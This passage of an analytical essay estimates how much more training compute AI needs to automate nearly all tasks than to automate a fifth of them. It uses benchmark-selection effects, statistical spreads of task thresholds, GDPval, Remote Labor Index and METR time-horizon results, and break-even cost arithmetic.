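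The extra compute for reinforcement learning might add to the differences between language tasks. If language tasks span 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute, reinforcement-learning tasks also span 4, and each reinforcement-learning task needs 4 OOMs more than a comparable language task, then the hardest reinforcement-learning task needs 8 OOMs more compute than the easiest language task. The reviewer notes that this matters only if tasks at both extremes have economic value.

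The comparison behind those extra 4 OOMs looks weaker now than in 2023. It matched AlphaStar and GPT-1 by parameter count rather than task performance, even though AlphaStar could beat most human players and GPT-1 was far from able to do anyone's job. Developers also now apply reinforcement learning to models already trained on text, so each new game no longer needs a separate system trained from scratch, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate. Work where feedback is slow or expensive may still require much more training compute.

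### How researchers choose benchmarks

Benchmark makers usually want tests that are neither too easy nor too hard for current models, and this can greatly narrow the spread of midpoints. Suppose a researcher keeps only benchmarks on which one particular model scores between 10% and 90%, and all the curves are logistic with slope k. Every midpoint must then lie within 2.2/k OOMs of that model's compute, so the midpoints can span at most 4.4/k OOMs, the same distance a single benchmark takes to go from 10% to 90%.

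With k = 1, the limit is 4.4 OOMs, between the 4 and 5 that Davidson read from Finnveden's two sets of fits. The match could be a coincidence, since the GPT-3 benchmarks had various slopes and nobody chose them by such a strict rule. But other collections fit the pattern. The midpoints of the Krajewski team's twelve benchmarks span about one median width, compared with two and a half for Epoch AI's capability index, whose benchmarks date from many different years and were hard for very different models.

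Some benchmark makers choose questions from an even narrower range. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, targeted scores between 46.9% and 74.6% for a pool of models fixed on 24 August 2026. On a logistic curve that starts at zero, this band covers about a quarter of the horizontal distance between 10% and 90%. By 14 October, the public ranking listed 108 models, of which 29 scored within the band and 22 above it, with a top score of 91.6%. A test built this way can suit the models available when it was made but contain almost none of the easiest or hardest questions on its subject.

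Easy benchmarks also disappear from the record as developers stop reporting scores on old tests. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic reported no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, though cost or marketing can also explain an omission. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that at least one model family had reached 80% on nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025. Hard questions are scarce because, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out, their writers must work near the limit of human ability and still be able to establish the right answer.

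Making new benchmarks very hard also widens the spread of midpoints. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends releasing benchmarks on which the best models score only 0.1% to 10%. Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, goes further and suggests questions so hard that models would still score zero after a threefold improvement. On a logistic curve with k = 1, scores of 0.1% and 10% are 6.9 and 2.2 OOMs short of the midpoint. Combining such a benchmark with one that the same models have nearly mastered can produce a midpoint spread much larger than 4.4 OOMs.

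Midpoints also come later when test makers filter out questions that existing models answer easily, or write questions that models will get wrong, as was done for ANLI. Both practices make a test harder for models without necessarily making it harder for people or more like paid work. Leaving ANLI out of the GPT-3 comparison therefore removed some real difficulty as well as some that the question writers had created on purpose.

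In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a broader kind of selection, in which AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. They are more interested in tasks that are easy for only one of them. Soccer, for example, is a good test for robots because most people can play it.

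Ignoring tasks that are easy for both people and AI should make the spread look smaller than it is, since those tasks need very little compute. Tasks that are hard for both matter less to Davidson's gap, because AI only has to match the people who do a job now. It doesn't need to predict hit songs reliably if no record executive can. However, focusing on tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI gives a collection more late midpoints than a random sample of work would have.

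Benchmarks also miss whole areas of the economy. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to match 43 benchmarks for AI agents to an official catalogue of 1,016 US occupations. Human annotators agreed with about 90% of the matches they checked. The benchmarks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment:

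| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

Wang and colleagues think benchmark makers favour tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers. These properties also make a task easier to train on. Narayanan suggests that AI improved so quickly at chess partly because it could play millions of games and learn immediately who had won, whereas nobody can give instant, accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. If so, the fields with the fewest benchmarks may also need the most compute, and a spread measured on existing benchmarks would be too small.

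Davidson's addition of 2 OOMs is in the right direction if these omissions have a larger effect than adversarial filtering and the search for AI's weak points. None of these sources measures which effect is larger. The answer also depends on the collection of benchmarks, since a set all released in the same year has a much narrower range than one built up over a decade.

### From a range to a share of tasks

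The range between the first and last benchmark and the distance between 20% and 100% of tasks are different quantities, and relating them requires an assumption about how the thresholds of all tasks are distributed. If the thresholds are normally distributed in log compute and the benchmarks are independent random draws from that distribution, ten benchmarks span 3.08 standard deviations on average. A range of 4 OOMs then implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 OOMs.

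In a normal distribution, the 20th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean and the 99th is 2.33 above it. Going from 20% to 99% of tasks therefore takes 3.17 standard deviations, or 4.1 OOMs. Going from 20% to 99.9% takes 3.93 standard deviations, or 5.1 OOMs. With a range of 3 OOMs, the step from 20% to 99% would be 3.1 OOMs, and with a range of 5 it would be 5.1.

Using the range as the gap, as Davidson did, thus gives nearly the right answer for ten benchmarks. It wouldn't for other numbers of benchmarks, because larger samples tend to include more extreme values. With a standard deviation of 1.3 OOMs, five benchmarks would span 3.0 OOMs on average and fifty would span 5.8, even though the gap is the same in both cases. Finnveden's graphs have about ten categories (ten in the sigmoid version and eight in the linear one), but most of these are averages over several benchmarks,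 which hides the differences within each category.

The observed range also depends on chance. Ten draws from a normal distribution span between 1.9 and 4.5 standard deviations about 90% of the time. An observed range of 4 OOMs is therefore compatible with a standard deviation anywhere from 0.9 to 2.2 OOMs, which puts the step from 20% to 99% between 2.8 and 6.8 OOMs. This uncertainty would remain even if Finnveden's extrapolations were perfect and the benchmarks were a random sample of work.

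The GPT-3 benchmarks were all short language tests, so their thresholds are probably more alike than those of randomly chosen jobs would be. Their spread reflects only the variation within that group. If half the variance across the economy is between groups of tasks and half is within them, the overall standard deviation is 1.8 OOMs and the step from 20% to 99% is 5.8 OOMs. Davidson raised the spread from 3 OOMs to 5, which amounts to assuming that the benchmarks captured only 36% of the variance.

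This calculation weights each benchmark equally, while Davidson weights tasks by what people earn from them. Suppose a tenth of cognitive work, by value, needs 4 OOMs more compute than the rest because it depends on reinforcement learning. With a standard deviation of 1.3 OOMs inside each group, the step from 20% to 99% of all work grows from 4.1 to 6.7 OOMs. If only a hundredth of the work needs the extra compute, the step is 4.6 OOMs. The reviewer's reinforcement-learning penalty could therefore add substantially to the step if it applied to a tenth of cognitive work, but much less if it applied to a hundredth.

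**The tail.** Davidson's endpoint is practically all tasks, but a normal distribution never reaches 100%. Other distributions that fit ten benchmarks equally well give different answers near the end. Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), adopts Davidson's idea of a gap but spreads the thresholds evenly:

share of tasks automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) / Δ

Here f₀ is the share automated at the start, C is effective compute, T is the compute that suffices for every task, and Δ is the gap in OOMs. The formula applies while C is between T/10^Δ and T. Epoch AI chose it for simplicity, and the model would also work with other functions. The table compares an even spread with a normal distribution and a logistic one, which has heavier tails. In each case, ten benchmarks would span 4 OOMs on average.

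| Distribution of thresholds | 20% to 99% of tasks (OOMs) | 20% to 99.9% (OOMs) | 20% to 99.99% (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Normal | 4.1 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Logistic | 4.2 | 5.9 | 7.5 |

The choice hardly matters up to 99%, but by 99.99% the estimates differ by almost a factor of two. Ten benchmarks can't settle which estimate is right, since there is a 90% chance that none of ten randomly chosen tasks is among the hardest 1%. That last 1% isn't negligible, because 1% of the world's labour is worth about $500 billion a year by the *Takeoff speeds report*'s rough figures.

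### Reliability and bundled tasks

Employers may also need a different success rate from the 90% at which Davidson compared benchmarks, since many tasks are worth automating only at a higher one. If every task had the same slope and required 99% instead of 90%, all the thresholds would rise by the same amount and the gap between them would stay the same. The gap widens if the requirements differ between tasks. Suppose that about two thirds of tasks require a success rate between 77% and 96%, spread around 90%, and that these requirements are unrelated to the tasks' midpoints. With a slope of k = 1, the standard deviation of the thresholds rises from 1.3 to 1.6 OOMs, and the step from 20% to 99% of tasks grows from 4.1 to 5.2 OOMs. With k = 2, the step grows to 4.4 OOMs.

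A score of 90% may also overstate how well a model can do the underlying task. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that older benchmarks are more saturated, even after accounting for how widely researchers use them. Targeted work like that behind the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores may partly explain this. If such work has raised scores more on some benchmarks than on others, the order in which benchmarks reach 90% is a poor guide to the order in which AI could take over the corresponding work.

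The way jobs combine tasks could instead make the gap much smaller. The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with 100 basic tasks that AI masters in random order. Each larger piece of work requires 90 of them, and automating part of it is practical only once AI can do 80 of the 90. On average, AI reaches that point after mastering about 89 of the 100 tasks, and it can do the whole piece of work only after mastering nearly all of them. If the thresholds of the basic tasks have a standard deviation of 1.3 OOMs, going from the 89th task to the last takes about 1.7 OOMs, compared with 4.4 from the 20th.

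This result depends on different kinds of work sharing most of their basic tasks. If translators and accountants need largely different skills, AI could automate most of one job long before it became useful in the other. Davidson also notes that if crossing the gap took decades, companies would have more time to reorganise work around partly capable AI. Useful automation could then begin well before the 89th task, and the gap would be closer to the one between the basic tasks.

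## Measurements on real work tasks

Davidson allowed 2 OOMs for the greater variety of paid work, without data to support the figure. Since 2025, several groups have tested AI on samples of paid work. None of them plots success against training compute, but their results show how much one model's success varies between kinds of work and how fast success rises from one generation of models to the next. Combined with the growth of effective compute, these results allow a rough estimate of the spread.

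### Office documents and freelance projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test that covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and the tasks take an expert about 7 hours on average. On 220 of them, other experts from the same occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a professional. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when the test launched in autumn 2025, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons.

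The win rate of OpenAI's models rose from 12.5% with GPT-4o to 39.0% with GPT-5, released 15 months later. By February 2026 the top score for wins and ties combined was 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* gives 84.9% for that model. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the strongest models came close to parity with professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but that every model did poorly in some other sectors.

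The Remote Labor Index (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is much harder. It consists of 240 complete freelance projects, including product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data dashboards. The projects took professionals 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate. At launch in October 2025, the rates ranged from 0.8% to 2.5%. By July 2026, they had reached 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

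Success here also depended on the kind of work. The early successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. Models usually failed at projects that required them to check their own visual work, such as architecture and game development.

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of GDPval's comparisons but only 6% of the RLI's projects. These scores are 4.4 apart in log-odds, the same distance as from 10% to 90% on a logistic curve. If both benchmarks have the same slope and a range from 0% to 100%, their midpoints are one full 10%-to-90% width apart, about as far as all twelve benchmarks spanned in the controlled runs of Krajewski and colleagues.

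Elapsed time can be roughly converted to compute. The best GDPval score rose by 1.8 in log-odds in the roughly eight months between Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.5, and the best RLI score rose by 2.0 in about nine months. At either pace, going from 10% to 90% takes about 1.6 years. If effective compute grows by 1.2 to 1.7 OOMs a year, that rise would require 2 to 3 OOMs on each benchmark, and the two benchmarks' midpoints would also be 2 to 3 OOMs apart.

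These are probably underestimates, because the RLI team ran later models differently from earlier ones. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the first models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a budget of $150 and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts. The original budget was $30, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore came from better conditions, and the same gain from training compute alone would have taken more OOMs.

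The amount of work a model does when answering also affects its GDPval score. On Artificial Analysis's own version of the test (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have stopped too early.

### Ratings from experienced workers

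*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much broader survey, finds smaller differences between occupations. It started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks and kept the 63% for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. It has results for 6,648 of these tasks so far. GPT-5 turned each task into one or more self-contained written assignments, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in at most 700 words. People with experience in the occupation then scored the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 means that a manager would accept the work without edits.

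Over some 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers reached that level. The rate varied between 22 groups of occupations, but none was close to 0% or 100%:

| Occupation group | Ratings | Acceptable without edits |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 5,235 | 64.9% |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% |
| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% |
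| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% |

The 19-point difference between repair and legal work is smaller than the gap between GDPval and the RLI, but it may still represent a lot of compute because success rose slowly in this survey. On tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, the best models went from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 70% in the third quarter of 2025, a gain of 0.35 in log-odds a year. Legal work is 0.8 in log-odds behind repair work, or 2.3 years at that pace. With effective compute growing by 1.2 to 1.7 OOMs a year, that is 2.7 to 3.9 OOMs. Repair and legal work, the two extremes, have relatively few ratings, so their success rates are uncertain. Office support and computer work each have more than 5,000 ratings, and the gap between them is about one year, or 1.2 to 1.7 OOMs.

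The same calculation gives an implausibly large width. At 0.35 in log-odds a year, the climb from 10% to 90% would take 12 years, or 15–21 OOMs, compared with 2–3 on GDPval. Part of the difference may be real, since thousands of varied tasks should produce a wider curve than a few hundred similar ones. Disagreement between raters probably explains more of it. If raters accepted 30% of worthless answers and rejected 20% of flawless ones, measured scores could only range from 30% to 80%. The rise from 60% to 70% would then cover a fifth of that range, and the width would fall to 7–10 OOMs. Mertens and colleagues think noise in the ratings is unlikely to bias their estimates much, but errors in a yes-or-no outcome do flatten a logistic curve.

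Their title refers to two ways AI might spread through the economy. In a crashing wave, models go quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length. In a rising tide, success rates on short and long tasks increase together. The survey supports the rising tide, since newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, and the improvement was similar in most occupation groups.

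Models with more than 100 billion parameters clearly beat smaller ones on short tasks, but only slightly on long ones. Model size is one of the two main components of training compute, so more compute by itself may help less with long tasks than a comparison of old and new models suggests.

### The time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures progress by the length of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. Episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) discusses METR's figure of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That figure is the human's working time, and the model may finish in minutes.

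To find the horizon, METR gives a model many tasks of known length and fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software and research tasks, β averages about 0.6, so doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. With that slope, Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed at about 80% of one-hour tasks and 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon. It would succeed at 90% of tasks that take a person about 23 minutes.

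METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. On tasks that involved operating a computer through web pages or the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months.

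Two years of progress is 2.4 to 3.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute at the usual growth rates. That is close to the distance between GDPval and the RLI, although METR's estimates for computer use are noisy. For OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, METR had only overall scores and had to assume a value for β.

### From task length to training compute

When METR's time horizons are plotted against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, the fitted line rises by a factor of 10^0.694, or about 5, for every tenfold increase in compute. With only OpenAI's GPT models, the factor is 10^0.509, or 3.2.

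A working month of about 167 hours is 10,000 minutes, so tasks from one minute to one month span 4 OOMs of length. Dividing by 0.694 or 0.509 gives the compute needed to move the horizon from one minute to one month, which is 5.8 or 7.9 OOMs. The same numbers can be used to calculate how much compute takes scores from low to near-saturated on tasks of a single length. Making tasks ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6 × log₂ 10, or 2.0. Ten times more compute therefore raises the log-odds on tasks of fixed length by 2.0 × 0.694 = 1.4, or by 1.0 with the GPT figure of 0.509.

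| | All models | GPT models only |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in task length per tenfold compute | 5-fold | 3.2-fold |
| One minute to one working month (OOMs of compute) | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| 10% to 90% on tasks of one length (OOMs) | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Lag of computer use, at 40 to 100 times shorter (OOMs) | 2.3–2.9 | 3.1–3.9 |

The midpoints of one-minute and one-month tasks are 1.8 widths apart in both columns. The compute estimates cancel out of this ratio. It is more than the one width that the twelve benchmarks in the controlled runs spanned, but less than the 2.5 widths on Epoch AI's capability index.

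Few tasks are as short as a minute or as long as a month. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, the middle 80% of tasks took between half an hour and 25 hours, a range of 1.7 OOMs. If task lengths follow a log-normal distribution, going from the shortest 20% of tasks to 99% of them requires handling tasks about 130 times as long. That takes 3.0 OOMs of compute with the steeper line and 4.1 with the GPT line. Weighting each task by the hours people spend on it would shift the distribution towards longer tasks without changing its spread. The survey probably contains too few long projects, because every task had to fit into a short prompt.

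The GPT line rests on four models (GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), and some of METR's measurements rely on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' horizons grew from one to four hours during 2025, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. With 14 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 13 percentage points. If those tasks alone determined the horizon, it would be uncertain by a factor of nearly two in either direction.

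**Missing and mixed compute figures.** Both lines are based entirely or heavily on models from before reasoning models became common, because many newer systems have no accurate public compute estimates. The lines also attribute all progress to physical compute. Qwen2-72B used about as much physical compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon, presumably because its developers had better data and methods. The conversion therefore understates the distance in effective compute.

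According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase, or 13.3 doublings, would take 7.1 years. If effective compute grows by 1.2 to 1.7 OOMs a year, that corresponds to 8.6 to 12.1 OOMs. With the four-month doubling time that METR measured for 2024, the same increase takes only 5.3 to 7.5 OOMs. Which estimate is the better guide depends on whether the recent speed-up came from faster growth in effective compute or from training that particularly suits long tasks.

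**A task's length is only part of its difficulty.** On the RLI, models were no less successful at projects that took professionals longer. The Center for AI Safety concluded that the time-horizon model fits these projects poorly. Models could not do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but finished some coding and digital art that takes a person hours. In Brand and Burnham's comparison, the top score in February 2026 was 74% on GDPval, whose tasks take a person about seven hours, but only 30% on APEX-Agents, whose banking, consulting and law tasks take about two. One reason may be that its developers deliberately made the APEX-Agents tasks harder for models and surrounded them with irrelevant files.

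Even tasks that take people very little time can be difficult for models. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* notes that people solve about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of under two minutes, while the best systems at the time solved little more than 40%. But models can quickly find information in texts that would take a person days to read.

Task length also mattered little in the survey of workers. A tenfold longer task lowered the log-odds of an acceptable answer by only 0.27, so the predicted success rate fell from 68% at ten minutes to 50% at 100 hours. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08 per tenfold increase. METR's own average slope is steeper still, at 0.6 per doubling or 2.0 per tenfold increase, perhaps because METR fitted each model separately. A 10,000-fold increase in length equals a quarter of a width on the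 survey's slope and 1.8 widths on METR's own slope.

The horizon is a misleading measure of speed when the slope is this shallow, because a small rise in the curve moves the point where it crosses 50% a long way. The survey's horizons doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's, even though success on tasks of a fixed length rose by only 8 to 10 points a year. This is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates, and why METR leaves out benchmarks where length barely predicts success, including one on understanding videos.

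### Wages, context and profit

Davidson weights tasks by wages, but most of these studies count every task equally. GDPval's occupations together earn $3 trillion a year, but each contributes the same number of tasks. The RLI records the price of each project. Its best agent at launch, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money on offer, $1,720 out of $143,991. Manus completed only about six projects, too few to tell whether expensive work is generally harder for AI. On a separate benchmark of freelance programming, METR found no significant relation between the price of a task and the success of OpenAI's o1.

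The samples also leave out much of the work that is likely to need the most compute. GDPval excludes physical work, private data, specialised software, conversation and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down). The RLI excludes teamwork and projects that require talking to the client. The survey leaves out the 37% of job tasks for which GPT-4 rated a language model as little use. METR notes that management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, are mostly absent from its nine benchmarks, and expects horizons across all valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

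Written assignments can also remove the hard part of a job. A full description of a leak, for example, already contains the results of the plumber's inspection, which may be one reason repair work scored so well in the survey. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length on average, and GPT-5 did worse. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an AI with an eight-hour horizon to a new employee or an outside contractor, who would take longer than someone who knows the job.

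None of the studies measures the compute at which automation becomes profitable, but GDPval's figures on time and cost show how far that point can be from a fixed score. Suppose a professional lets a model try a task, reviews the result, and does the work from scratch if it isn't good enough. With w for the chance that the model's work is good enough, this saves money if

w > (cost of running the model + cost of review) / cost of doing the task

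On GDPval's 220 tasks, doing a task costs $361 on average and reviewing it costs $86, while the model costs very little. A model therefore has to succeed about 24% of the time to break even. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have raised the total cost, while GPT-5 would have cut it by about 15%.

This calculation leaves out harmful mistakes. When GPT-5's deliverable lost to a professional's, experts judged it catastrophic about 3% of the time, for instance because it gave a wrong diagnosis. These failures make up nearly 2% of all its deliverables. If reviewers missed half of them and each missed failure cost $20,000, the expected loss would be $183 per task, and the break-even rate would rise from 24% to 75%. Reaching the higher rate would take 1.1 OOMs more compute, assuming a slope of k = 2, which is about what GDPval's rise implies.
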